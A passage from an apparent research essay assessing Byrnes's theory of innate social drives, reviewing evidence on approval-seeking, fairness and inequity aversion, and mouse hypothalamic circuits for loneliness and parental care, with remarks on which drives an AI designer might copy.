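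As a commenter on the March post pointed out, nothing corrects imagined approval if the imagined judge approves of the wrong things. A commenter on *6 reasons* described something like this. They had deliberately replaced their imagined judge with a fictional character, and began to feel proud of selfish acts. This is only one person's account, but it is what Byrnes's theory would predict.

### How punishment gets started

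Byrnes first explained why people punish norm-breakers in the same way he explained why they follow norms. If a student's friends admire honesty, she can impress them by being honest or by criticising a liar.

A reader found a gap in this explanation. Criticising a liar impresses onlookers only if they already take it as a sign that the critic values honesty. In a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, onlookers would have no reason to take it that way, so the wish for approval couldn't start the practice of punishment. Sympathy for victims might explain why people punish harmful acts, but not why they also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

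Byrnes replied with a two-step explanation. Quarrels begin for reasons unrelated to norms. For example, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth's lobbying threatens to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice begins to treat Beth as an enemy and lashes out. Everyone sees many quarrels like this and learns that people get angry at anyone who does something they dislike.

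Anger can then work as a signal. For example, Carol admires Doris, who loves baggy jeans. If Carol mocks Ella's skinny jeans, Doris will conclude that Carol loves baggy jeans too, and Carol enjoys the thought of Doris's approval. The reader found this plausible but wanted to know how the friend–enemy parameter changes. Byrnes hasn't worked that out, so the first step is still incomplete. That step also relies on the hostile half of the circuit, which he wants to leave out of machines. A machine without that half might still learn to punish norm-breakers by watching people do it.

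*Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a rival theory, in which people have psychological machinery dedicated to learning norms, obeying them and punishing those who don't. In 2008 Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues found that three-year-olds protested when a puppet played a new game the wrong way, although the mistake harmed no one. This fits the rival theory, but children that age have seen plenty of scolding and could have learned to protest from it. Robert Kurzban and colleagues reported in 2007 that adults paid more to punish a selfish player when other people would know about it. Approval therefore seems to strengthen punishment, whatever the origin of the urge to punish.

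### Whether status explains all of this

In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson argue that much human behaviour serves selfish motives, including the pursuit of prestige, that people hide even from themselves. The strongest form of this view is that people generally choose whatever will bring them the most prestige in future, and that self-deception helps them get it.

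Byrnes agrees that prestige is a real and sometimes very important motive. But he thinks that when he brings Zoe good news, her happiness is rewarding in itself, and any rise in her opinion of him is incidental. People sometimes act to satisfy Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom can raise their standing at work. Byrnes also rejects a specific instinct for self-deception as neuroscientifically implausible.

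His other example is his own honesty. He concludes that he cares about being honest and correct, and not mainly about what others will think. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. This looks like concern for his reputation, but he feels it even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie. He also hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing in public when he is sure he is right.

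Introspection is weak evidence against a theory that says people misread their own motives. Byrnes also admits that the two views predict almost the same behaviour. They should differ most when nobody can find out what someone did. In 1994 Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues let people share ten dollars with a stranger, and even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what. About two thirds kept everything. The rest gave something, which a pure status-seeker would have no reason to do because it could not improve their reputation. They may have acted from pride, sympathy or habit.

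### Praise and money in the brain

In 2008 Keise Izuma and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people who won money in one task and saw other people's supposed impressions of them in another. Praise and money activated overlapping parts of the striatum. Many later studies have compared the two kinds of reward, usually by having people press a button quickly to win one or the other.

Vanova, Aldridge-Waddon and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing*, scanned 20 adults playing a game for money and social prizes. Each prize was a short video of the player's avatar, which held a jar of coins for a money prize and joined a group activity or received applause for a social one. Waiting for either kind of prize activated similar brain regions, and a direct comparison found no significant difference, though a study this small could easily miss one. People who said they enjoyed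 admiration won more of both the social prizes (r = 0.50) and the money prizes (r = 0.60), so wanting admiration may go with trying harder in general.

*Blunted ventral striatal reactivity to social reward* also reports overlapping responses, including in the ventral striatum, a region central to reward. *Your smile won't affect me* reports that this region responded when people expected smiles but not when they expected money. However, the response covered only five of the small blocks into which a scanner divides the brain, and the money appeared as pictures of wallets, which people rated less rewarding than the faces.

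These results show that social rewards engage the brain's general reward system. They cannot show that the reward is innate, because money engages the same system and nobody is born wanting money. Byrnes argues that approval must bring an innate reward because it feels good within about a second, before people think about its long-term benefits, but finding a banknote also feels good at once. Scanners are also too coarse to identify the small groups of hypothalamic cells that his theory depends on.

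In *Defining Social Reward*, Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues reviewed 384 experiments on people and other animals and found no agreed definition of a social reward. Some researchers think people are born preferring happy faces and gentle touch, while others think infants learn to value company because it brings food and shelter. The animal experiments used real encounters, but most human experiments used pictures, and a photograph of a smiling stranger is a poor substitute for a friend's approval.

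### Exclusion and being watched

Researchers often study rejection with Cyberball, a computer game in which the other players stop throwing the ball to the participant. In 2015 Chris Hartgerink and colleagues pooled 120 Cyberball studies with 11,869 participants and found that exclusion had a very large effect on how people felt, about 1.4 standard deviations. Lisa Zadro and colleagues had shown in 2004 that exclusion hurts even when people know they are playing against a computer. Byrnes could explain this as a predictor reacting to the appearance of rejection, just as someone might stay nervous about a spider in a sealed box.

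Byrnes's circuit should not make an enemy's rejection painful. But in 2007 Karen Gonsalkorale and Kipling Williams found that exclusion in Cyberball hurt people about as much when they were told the other players belonged to the Ku Klux Klan as when the players were from their own side. Byrnes thinks loneliness has a separate circuit, which exclusion may trigger whoever is responsible. If so, Cyberball provides little evidence about approval reward.

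Brain scans of people being socially excluded have also become harder to interpret. A well-known 2003 study by Naomi Eisenberger and colleagues linked exclusion to a part of the cingulate cortex that also responds to physical pain. But when Laetitia Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Nathan Spreng pooled 53 studies in 2021, they found no reliable response there.

Experiments on audiences come closer to testing approval-seeking. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 results from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants. People behaved more generously when others could observe them, but the correlation was only 0.14, so observation explained about 2 per cent of the variation in generosity. The effect was larger when someone was actually watching than when people only felt watched, and larger when people's choices had real consequences.

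Cañigueral and Hamilton (2019), in *Being watched*, showed participants a video of a woman and led some to believe that she could see them. Those participants made more generous choices and looked at her less. The increase in generosity was larger in people with more socially anxious traits. This fits Byrnes's idea that arousal strengthens the wish for approval, but fear of the practical consequences of disapproval would produce the same pattern.

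Autistic people seem to respond less to an audience. In 2011 Izuma and colleagues tested about ten autistic adults and a similar number of non-autistic adults. Only the non-autistic group gave more to charity when someone was watching. Both groups did better on an attention task with an observer present, so the autistic participants had evidently noticed the observer. In 2013 Eilidh Cage and colleagues found that autistic adults could manage their reputations but were less inclined to. Both studies were small, and neither shows that the difference comes from an innate circuit.

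### Why some people want approval more than others' happiness

If one circuit produces both compassion and the wish for approval, people with a lot of one might be expected to have a lot of the other. Byrnes thinks the two vary fairly independently, and he explains this by what usually sets off the circuit. Phoebe, an imaginary example, barely reacts to people she glimpses or overhears but reacts strongly when they look at her or speak to her. Someone else might react to every glimpse but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. The following numbers, which are invented, multiply the daily count of each kind of event by the arousal it causes:

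| | Glimpses and overheard voices | Eye contact and direct address | Share from people attending to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoebe | 50 × 0.1 = 5 | 20 × 0.8 = 16 | 76% |
| Person who avoids eye contact | 50 × 0.5 = 25 | 3 × 1.0 = 3 | 11% |

Phoebe would learn mainly to seek approval, while the other person would learn mainly to care how people feel. Byrnes suggests that many autistic people resemble the other person.

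The imaging evidence doesn't fit this neatly. *Processing of social and monetary rewards in autism spectrum disorders* reports that autistic participants had a weaker response in the ventral striatum while waiting for either kind of reward. Avoiding eye contact wouldn't explain the weaker response to money. Haffey, Hsu and Chakrabarti (2025), in *Autistic traits modulate neural and behavioral responses to social vs nonsocial rewards*, found that among 37 adults, those with more autistic traits gave lower ratings to pictures of happy people at events such as weddings and sports matches. The people in such pictures are mostly happy about something other than the viewer, so on Byrnes's account the ratings reflect sympathy, which he expects to be closer to typical in autistic people. But the researchers didn't ask whether anyone had an autism diagnosis, and rating a photograph is a poor measure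 of compassion.

Byrnes also predicts that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will have a stronger desire for status relative to their compassion. He hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction. In sociopaths, he thinks, arousal is so low that both drives are very weak. The psychologist Martha Stout observed that sociopaths often appeal for pity, and Byrnes's explanation is that they have so little desire for status that they don't mind how this makes them look. But in 2014 Lucy Foulkes and colleagues found that people with more psychopathic traits reported enjoying cruelty more and kindness less. Low arousal should have weakened their pleasure in cruelty too, unless that pleasure comes from another drive, such as the wish to be feared.

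The theory is also too easy to fit to a person after the fact. Byrnes suspects that a strong reaction to attention can make someone crave it, as in narcissistic personality disorder, while a still stronger one makes them avoid it. Researchers could test the theory by measuring how much people's pupils widen at a glimpse of someone and at direct eye contact. They could then use those measurements to predict how much each person will help a stranger in private and how much more they will give in front of an audience.

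## Fairness: a separate drive or a product of others?

The wish for approval can explain why people share more when someone is watching. It less easily explains why many people in experiments give up their own money to stop a stranger from getting a larger share. People may have a separate innate drive for fairness, which an engineer would have to find and copy. Or fairness may come from anger, sympathy and the wish for approval, together with rules that children learn from the people around them. Byrnes thinks fairness develops from innate reactions, but he hasn't proposed a circuit specifically for it.

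### A formula for disliking inequality

The best-known model of fairness comes from economics. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that some people care about how their payoff compares with other people's, as well as about how much they get. For two people, the value of an outcome is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here x is a person's own payoff and y is the other person's. The number α sets how much someone minds having less, and β sets how much they mind having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α ≥ β and 0 ≤ β < 1.

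They apply the formula to the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers to split some money, and the other, the responder, either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Suppose a proposer with 10 units offers the student 2 and keeps 8. If her α is 1, accepting is worth

2 − 1 × (8 − 2) = −4

Refusing is worth 0, so she refuses. More generally, an offer of s leaves a gap of 10 − 2s, and she is indifferent when s equals α times that gap. Her lowest acceptable offer is therefore

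s = 10α / (1 + 2α)

This is about 3.3 when α is 1, and it is 2 when α is 1/3. It stays below 5 however large α gets.

A proposer whose β is above 0.5 will offer half willingly, because giving away one unit narrows the gap by two. But a selfish proposer also has a reason to offer a decent share, since the responder might refuse a small one, so a large offer is only weak evidence that the proposer is generous. In the studies Fehr and Schmidt collected, 71 per cent of offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the money, and fewer than 4 per cent were below a fifth. Offers were only slightly lower in an Indonesian experiment with stakes worth three months' income.

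The model also explains why people who care about equality can look selfish in a market. In a 1991 experiment run in four countries, Alvin Roth and colleagues had nine proposers compete for one responder. Within about six rounds the responder was getting nearly everything. A proposer who hated this inequality couldn't prevent it by offering less, because someone else would win with a higher offer.

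### The same offer with different intentions

The formula describes choices that several brain mechanisms could each produce. A responder might compare the two payoffs, get angry at a stingy person or follow a rule about equal shares. Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter but left them out to keep the model simple.

In 2003 Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested how much intentions matter by changing what else the proposer could have offered. When the proposer offered 2 units out of 10 but could have offered an equal split, 44 per cent of responders refused. When the only alternative was to offer nothing, 9 per cent refused. The formula predicts the same refusal rate in both cases because the payoffs from the 2-unit offer are identical. When the proposer had no choice, 18 per cent still refused, so some people seem to dislike the unequal result itself.

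Byrnes's friend–enemy parameter could produce most of this pattern without a fairness drive. Suppose the responder values each unit the proposer gets at w, which is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. Accepting 2 units while the proposer keeps 8 is worth 2 + 8w, so the responder refuses if w is below −0.25. A stingy offer might push w that low, much as Beth's lobbying for sushi turned Alice against her. The same offer would give less cause for anger if the proposer had no alternative. This is only an interpretation, since nobody has measured such a parameter in these games.

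People also mind inequality less when nobody has slighted them. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) describes an experiment in which students chose between 400 for each person and 400 for themselves with 750 for the other person. About 69 per cent chose the second, although someone with an α of 1 would value it at only 50. Students may be unusual, however. In the studies the paper reviews, 7 to 12 per cent of students were averse to inequality in both directions, compared with 23 to 68 per cent of people in broader samples.

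Fehr and Charness also report a pooled analysis of 297 estimates from 41 articles:

| Type of experiment | α, minding having less | β, minding having more |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| One person simply divides the money | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Each person's result depends on the other's choices | 0.73 | 0.21 |

People in the last kind of experiment are more likely to see each other as opponents. They mind an opponent's advantage more and their own advantage less, which is the expected effect of a shift towards "enemy". An engineer looking for two fixed innate numbers would have trouble choosing which row to copy.

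### Cucumbers and grapes

In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys seemed to resent unequal rewards. Five females traded tokens for cucumber while a neighbour received grapes, which capuchins much prefer. The five often refused to trade or rejected the cucumber, sometimes throwing it at the experimenter.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich pointed out that refusing the cucumber makes the inequality worse, because the neighbour keeps her grape. Suppose cucumber is worth 1, a grape is worth 3, and a monkey's α, the weight it gives to having less than its neighbour, is 1. Eating the cucumber is then worth 1 − 2 = −1, while refusing it is worth 0 − 3 = −3. A monkey that followed Fehr and Schmidt's formula would eat the cucumber, so the protest must come from something else, such as anger at the experimenter.

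Simple disappointment could also explain the capuchins' refusals, because they refused more often even when the experimenter put the grape in an empty cage. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation with the original data from 23 studies, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. The odds of a refusal were about 67 per cent higher when a better reward was on show. Giving that reward to a partner had no further effect on average, though the uncertainty allows for an effect of up to about 40 per cent in either direction. The analysis covered only tasks in which animals accept or reject a reward. Even so, the most famous evidence for an ancient sense of fairness now looks weak.

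Bonobos may be an exception. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) tested six bonobos and added older data, for a total of nine animals. The odds of trading a token were about three times as high when the partner got the same food as when the partner got something better. In a second experiment, either a person or a machine handed out the food, with or without a partner present. If bonobos resent inequality, they should have refused more often whenever a partner got the better food, but they did so only when the machine handed it out. Only three animals were in the machine group, and Radovanović and colleagues have no explanation for the difference.

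The bonobos in the first experiment were also more tolerant of a partner getting better food if the two often groomed each other. This would fit the idea that a friend's pleasure is rewarding, but Radovanović and colleagues warn that the result is unstable.

### What infants and children object to

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a scene in which a wooden character with eyes struggled to climb a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the researchers offered both, 26 of 28 babies aged 6 or 10 months reached for the helper. In the much larger ManyBabies replication, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants and included 567 in the analysis. Only about 49 per cent of those who saw the helping scene chose the helper. The preference is therefore much weaker than it first seemed, develops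 later, or doesn't exist. Even a reliable preference for helpers wouldn't show that babies want equal shares.

*Young Children's Development of Fairness Preference* describes an experiment in which 19-month-olds looked longer when one puppet got both of two items than when each got one. Similar studies suggest that 15-month-olds expect equal shares, and *The Altruism Prioritization Engine* cites evidence from four-month-olds. Babies tend to look longer at surprising events, so these results are about what babies expect. In a brain-like learner, such an expectation would belong to the world model and would not by itself make an unequal share unpleasant.

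Older children will give up treats to avoid inequality. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. The experimenter set out a division of treats, which one child in each pair could accept or reject. If the child rejected it, neither child got any. Some divisions gave each child one treat. Others gave the deciding child one treat and the other child four, or the reverse.

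Children in all seven societies came to reject getting less, by age 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada and by about 10 in a Maya community in Mexico. Only children in the United States, Canada and Uganda also came to reject getting more, and they did so several years later. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who may have passed on a norm of equal sharing.

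Young children who object to getting less than others may not be concerned with fairness. Blake and colleagues suggest that they may want to stop a rival from getting ahead. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* adds that people reject a small share even when nobody else gets the rest, so some of their reaction may be frustration at missing out.

The later objection to getting more is harder to explain. With four treats for the chooser and one for the other child, accepting is worth 4 − 3β, so a child should reject the offer only if β is above 4/3. Fehr and Schmidt rule out even a β of 1, because they find it implausible that anyone would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead. A fourth treat may be worth less to a child than the first, but a child who rejects the offer still gives up all four. Sympathy doesn't explain the rejection well either, because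 the other child also loses a treat.

A learned rule or a wish to look fair seems more likely. In 2014 Alex Shaw and colleagues found that children aged 6 to 8 shared more fairly when the experimenter would know whether they had been fair. *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion* (Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) tested 120 Finnish children and found that even 5-year-olds preferred throwing away a spare item to keeping it. It found no sign that the children were favouring relatives or expecting a favour in return. An innate drive could still mature late, as puberty does, but then it should appear in more than three of the seven societies that Blake and colleagues tested. Children in the other four may have developed it after the ages tested.

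### Offers in small-scale societies

Henrich and colleagues took the ultimatum game to 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers, and published the first results in 2001. Behaviour varied much more than it had among students:

| Group | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
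| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 |

The most common Machiguenga offer was 15 per cent, and responders almost always accepted. The formula gives someone who accepts 15 per cent an α of at most about 0.21. Some Au and Gnau responders also refused offers of more than half, which the formula predicts nobody will do. In those societies, accepting a large gift creates a debt and can put the receiver in a subordinate position, and players evidently applied their own rules about gifts to the game.

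Average offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and had to cooperate more with people outside their family to make a living. These correlations come from a few groups and don't show what caused the differences. They do make it unlikely that genes fix what counts as a fair share, but people everywhere may still inherit a readiness to get angry when someone breaks the local rule.

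In 2007 Björn Wallace and colleagues compared identical and non-identical Swedish twins and estimated that genes explained about 42 per cent of the variation in which offers people would refuse. Inherited differences in temper could produce this result as easily as differences in a fairness circuit.

### Brain responses to unfair offers

In 2003 Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned 19 people as they received offers in the ultimatum game. Unfair offers activated the anterior insula, a region of cortex that also responds to pain and disgust, and people with a stronger response refused more often. When the same offers came from a computer, the response was weaker and people refused less often. This again suggests that people react to the other person as well as to the amount of money.

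The insula response doesn't show that the brain has a circuit specifically for fairness. Chang, Brent and colleagues (2014), in *Neuroethology of Primate Social Behavior*, argue that most brain circuits used in social behaviour also serve other purposes, and that moral disgust relies largely on systems for pain and bodily feelings. When Daria Knoch and colleagues (2006) used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the right prefrontal cortex, people accepted more unfair offers but still called them unfair. Judging an offer and acting on that judgement must therefore depend on partly different processes.

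Brain scans offer some evidence that people feel discomfort at having more than others. In 2010 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues gave 50 dollars to one randomly chosen man in each pair, then scanned both men as they considered further payments. Reward regions responded more to money for the partner in the richer men, and more to money for themselves in the poorer men. As adults, the men had already learned their society's norms, and sympathy for the unlucky partner could have produced the same response in the richer men.

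### What a designer could copy

Resentment at getting less is more likely to have an innate basis, but it seems like a bad thing to put in a powerful machine. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, someone with an α of 4 who has less than another person would give up a dollar to cost that person 1.25 dollars. A machine like that might destroy things people value because it had less than they did. Resentment protects people from exploitation because others learn not to make them insulting offers, but a machine that negotiates for someone could instead have a policy of refusing bad deals.

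Discomfort at having more would be more useful in a machine that came to control a great deal. If it compared itself with one person and had a β between 0.5 and 1, it would share its surplus but not throw it away. With more people, sharing would require a higher β, because a gift to one of them reduces the average gap by less. With nine other people, β would have to be above 0.9.

A programmer could type Fehr and Schmidt's formula straight into the reward function, and researchers have tried versions of it in simple artificial agents. But the formula covers only inequality between oneself and others. Suppose a machine that gets nothing has to divide 10 units of food between two villages. With α at 1, and with the gaps averaged as Fehr and Schmidt do for larger groups, its results are:

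| Division | Value to the machine |
|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | −(10 + 0)/2 = −5 |
| 5 and 5 | −(5 + 5)/2 = −5 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 |

The machine has no preference for equal shares between the villages, and it would prefer that neither got anything. Setting α to zero would remove the preference for waste, but the machine would then have no preference among these divisions. The designer would also have to decide what counts as a payoff for a machine and whom it should compare itself with. Those questions are easy to answer in laboratory games because strangers arrive as equals and play for money.

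I think the evidence best fits the view that fairness is a learned norm with innate supports. Anger gives people a reason to punish unfairness, and the desire for approval gives them a reason to avoid it. A designer could copy the reward from approval and leave out the anger, but the machine would still have to learn what counts as fair from the people whose approval rewarded it, so the norm it learned would depend on whether they were Machiguenga, Aché or the staff of an AI company.

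Copying sympathy alone could make a machine less fair. In 1995 Daniel Batson and colleagues told volunteers about a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment and let them move her ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. Nearly three quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt moved her up, compared with a third of those asked to stay objective.

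## How much of the circuitry neuroscience has mapped

To copy sympathy, or to balance it with another drive, a designer would need a description precise enough to program. The ideal, according to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, is readable pseudocode, the steps of a program written partly in plain language. It should match how people behave, make evolutionary sense and come with an account of how neurons carry it out. Nobody has such a description for any human social drive.

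A usable specification of a drive would identify the groups of cells behind it, trace their inputs and outputs, and give the computation, which is the rule that turns those inputs into outputs. It would also explain which signals train the learner and how the circuit develops. A programmer mostly needs the computation and the training signals, because a machine has no neurons. But researchers usually have to find the cells and their connections first, and they have made the most progress on this in mice.

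### Loneliness and reunion in mice

Mice that have been alone seek extra contact when they meet a companion again, much as hungry mice eat more. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, used this rebound to look for the drive behind it. In Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, they separated adult female siblings for up to five days and then reunited them. The longer the mice had been apart, the more they interacted, and an hour together satisfied the need built up over five days.

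The researchers made neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus, glow when active, and filmed them through a tiny implanted lens. One group, the isolation neurons, was active while a mouse was alone and fell silent when a companion arrived. Another group, the reunion neurons, did the reverse. The isolation neurons are excitatory. About 80 per cent of the reunion neurons are inhibitory, and some connect directly to the isolation neurons, so company can switch off the loneliness signal.

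Liu and colleagues then used light to turn genetically modified neurons on and off. Activating the isolation neurons made mice that already had company seek more of it. The mice also avoided the place where this happened, which suggests the signal is unpleasant. Silencing these neurons reduced the rebound. Activating the reunion neurons felt good to the mice and also reduced the rebound. But silencing them did not increase it, so mice may have other ways of telling when they have had enough company.

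Different branches of the circuit have different effects. Stimulating the isolation neurons' connections to the habenula, a region involved in unpleasant feelings, made mice avoid a place without changing how much they ate or socialised. Stimulating a branch to appetite cells made the mice eat less, with no sign of distress. The reunion neurons connect to the ventral tegmental area, and dopamine rose in a reward region when the mice met again.

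For a designer, the most revealing result is that the circuit seems to detect touch. Mice that could hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider had about as large a rebound as mice that had lived alone. Blind mice had normal rebounds, but a drug that dulled touch made reunions last longer. Isolated mice sought less company after running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, but a bare tunnel had no such effect. The cloth quietened more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons and activated about 35 per cent of the reunion neurons.

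The innate rule therefore seems closer to "soft contact is good after a time without it" than to "company is good". This fits Byrnes's view that innate detectors are crude. If a machine had an exact copy of the drive, a piece of cloth might partly satisfy it. The rule may also vary among mice, since a second strain showed no preference for the cloth tunnel.

A programmer could already write a rough version. Let n be the need for company, from 0 to 1, updated every hour:

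alone: n → n + 0.025 × (1 − n)

in company: n → n − 0.95 × n

With these invented rates, a need that starts at 0 reaches about 0.95 after five days alone, and an hour of company removes 95 per cent of it. That roughly matches the mice, but many other formulas would too, and Liu and colleagues don't propose a formula. This one also leaves out the reward. The dopamine at reunion could reflect the pleasure of touch or relief from loneliness. If a learner were rewarded only for relief, it could earn reward by repeatedly leaving its friends and coming back.

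### Parental care in mice

Parental care is closer to compassion, because the parent acts for someone else's benefit. The best-studied cells involved in parental care are also in the preoptic area and contain galanin, a signalling molecule. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) reviews the evidence that these cells help produce care. Destroying them makes mice look after pups less. Activating them makes males less aggressive and leads both sexes to groom pups more.

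Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, traced the connections with a modified rabies virus that spreads backwards from a neuron to the cells that send it signals. The galanin neurons receive signals from more than 20 brain areas and send them to about 20. They form fairly separate pools according to where their signals go, and the researchers used light to test three of these:

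| Where the pool sends its signals | Effect of activating it |
|---|---|
| Periaqueductal grey, a midbrain area that helps produce innate behaviour | More grooming of pups |
| Ventral tegmental area | More climbing over a barrier to reach pups |
| Medial amygdala | Less fighting between males and less investigation of a strange male by females |

The second pool made virgin males cross the barrier more often, but they still attacked the pups when they reached them. The motivation to reach a pup is evidently separate from the motivation to care for it. An engineer who copied only the motivation to reach others could build a machine that seeks people out without treating them any more kindly.

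Other cells promote attacks on pups. Jamieson and Kohl describe one such group in a region next to the hypothalamus. This group and the preoptic cells that promote care inhibit each other, and a female's reproductive state can shift the balance between them. Byrnes expects his friend–enemy parameter to likewise consist of two opposed groups of neurons. But the mouse circuit switches how an adult treats a pup, and nobody has shown that it changes how the adult values the pup's feelings.

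The balance also depends on hormones, hunger and experience. In *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, Logeman, Horvath and colleagues (2025) removed the receptor for male hormones from galanin neurons in virgin male mice. The mice stopped attacking pups and groomed them more. According to Jamieson and Kohl, hunger can make virgin females neglect or attack pups, but it doesn't make them attack if they have already spent time with pups. A faithful copy of the drive would need rules for all of these influences, or a designer would have to decide which to leave out.

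Researchers know something about how the circuit trains the learner. In virgin female mice, dopamine neurons are most active during contact with a pup, and this response shrinks as the mice get better at carrying pups back to the nest. Briefly silencing the neurons during contact makes the mice worse at retrieving pups later. Mother rats will press a lever to get pups, in some tests more often than for cocaine. But a programmer would most need to know how signals from a pup become rewarding, which Jamieson and Kohl call an important open question.

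*Sensory input, sex and function shape hypothalamic cell type development* (Kaplan, Logeman and colleagues, 2025) followed 147 types of neuron in and around the preoptic area and could recognise nearly all of them before birth. The types involved in adult social behaviour tended to mature late, and many types changed most around weaning and puberty. In mice whose pheromone-sensing organ didn't work, these neurons developed on a different schedule. Jamieson and Kohl also describe a preprint in which young mice suddenly began caring for younger siblings between 14 and 15 days of age, whatever their earlier social experience.

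| Part of the specification | Loneliness and reunion | Parental care |
|---|---|---|
| Cell groups | Two main groups identified | Several identified, some for care and some for attack |
| Inputs and outputs | Main ones mapped | Over 20 input areas and about 20 output areas mapped |
| Computation | Direction of the main effects known, formula unknown | Direction of the main effects known, formula unknown |
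| Training signals | Dopamine rises at reunion, exact cause unknown | Dopamine helps mice learn to retrieve pups, source of the reward unclear |
| Development | Most cell types present before birth, later wiring largely unknown | Starting age and some effects of puberty and pregnancy known |

Both circuits are also easier to study than the ones Byrnes most wants to copy, because companions and pups can trigger them directly through touch, smell or sound. Neither result explains how an innate circuit could respond to news about what an absent person thinks.

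### Cell atlases of the human hypothalamus

*A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* (Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues, 2025) sorts 433,369 cell nuclei from 11 donors into 452 types by their gene activity. It also maps where many of the types are in slices of tissue.

Of the 413 clusters of human neurons, 131 had no match in mice. This was partly because the human and mouse samples covered slightly different areas. But in the middle of the hypothalamus, which both samples covered well, 30 of 91 human clusters still had no match. We can't tell from matching alone whether the human cells do anything that mouse cells don't.

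Even hunger, probably the hypothalamic drive that researchers know best, differs between mice and people. In people, one group of appetite-suppressing neurons carries receptors both for leptin, a hormone from body fat, and for the hormone that the weight-loss drug semaglutide imitates. In mice, these receptors are on separate groups of neurons. A programmer who copied the mouse version would therefore get some of the human inputs wrong. Social drives probably differ more between the two species than hunger does.

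The atlas also doesn't label cells by the behaviour they control. Liu and colleagues found the cells behind the reunion effect by examining mouse brains soon after a reunion, when recently active neurons still carried a chemical trace. Researchers can't do this with people. They can look for human cells that resemble the mouse ones, but they need other methods to learn what those cells do.

### Scans, electrodes and injuries

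Brain scans show activity in living people, but only in blocks that each contain many neurons. In *Functional Architecture of the Human Hypothalamus*, Lee, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) studied 104 resting adults with an unusually powerful scanner, using blocks 1.1 millimetres across, compared with about 3 millimetres in earlier work. They could divide the hypothalamus into four parts based on which areas' activity rose and fell together, whereas Tadross and colleagues had found more than 400 clusters of neurons there. Even a much sharper scanner could miss cells like Liu and colleagues' isolation and reunion neurons, which do opposite things in the same small nucleus.

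Shame caused by electrical stimulation is hard to match to a mouse circuit. In one patient, current from an electrode near the ventromedial hypothalamus caused profound shame, sadness and fear, but no anger. In mice, activating certain cells in the same region causes attacks. The species may differ, or the current may have reached different cells. Single pulses at the site also triggered responses in the amygdala and hippocampus.

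Finer probes can record individual neurons, and surgeons have recently used long silicon ones to do this in people during operations, including in the hippocampus and cingulate cortex. Byrnes thinks the cingulate cortex may help people read others' feelings, but the team recorded there only once and didn't record from the hypothalamus. Surgeons place such probes where a patient's treatment requires them, so researchers can't freely choose which social circuits to record.

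Evidence also comes from people with injuries or disease near the pituitary gland. Some of them lack vasopressin, a hormone made by hypothalamic neurons close to those that make oxytocin. In 2023 Cihan Atila, Mirjam Christ-Crain and colleagues gave MDMA, a drug that normally causes a large release of oxytocin, to 15 such patients and 15 healthy people. Oxytocin in the blood rose sharply in the healthy group and barely in the patients, who also reported weaker feelings of closeness and empathy. This suggests that oxytocin-making neurons contribute to human social feeling. The study doesn't show what rule those neurons follow, and such damage often affects several hormones.

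### The mixed record of oxytocin

If oxytocin alone produced trust or compassion, researchers could map the circuitry by finding the cells that respond to it and working outwards. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave volunteers a nasal spray of oxytocin or a placebo before a game in which they could entrust money to a stranger. Thirteen of the 29 people given oxytocin handed over the maximum, compared with 6 of the 29 given the placebo.

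In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 677 people and found no overall increase in trust. In 2021 Linmarie Sikich and colleagues reported a trial in 290 autistic children and teenagers, in which 24 weeks of oxytocin spray improved social behaviour no more than a placebo. These results remove much of the direct evidence that oxytocin makes people trusting or sociable. They don't show that the brain's own oxytocin is unimportant, because a spray may deliver too little to the right cells.

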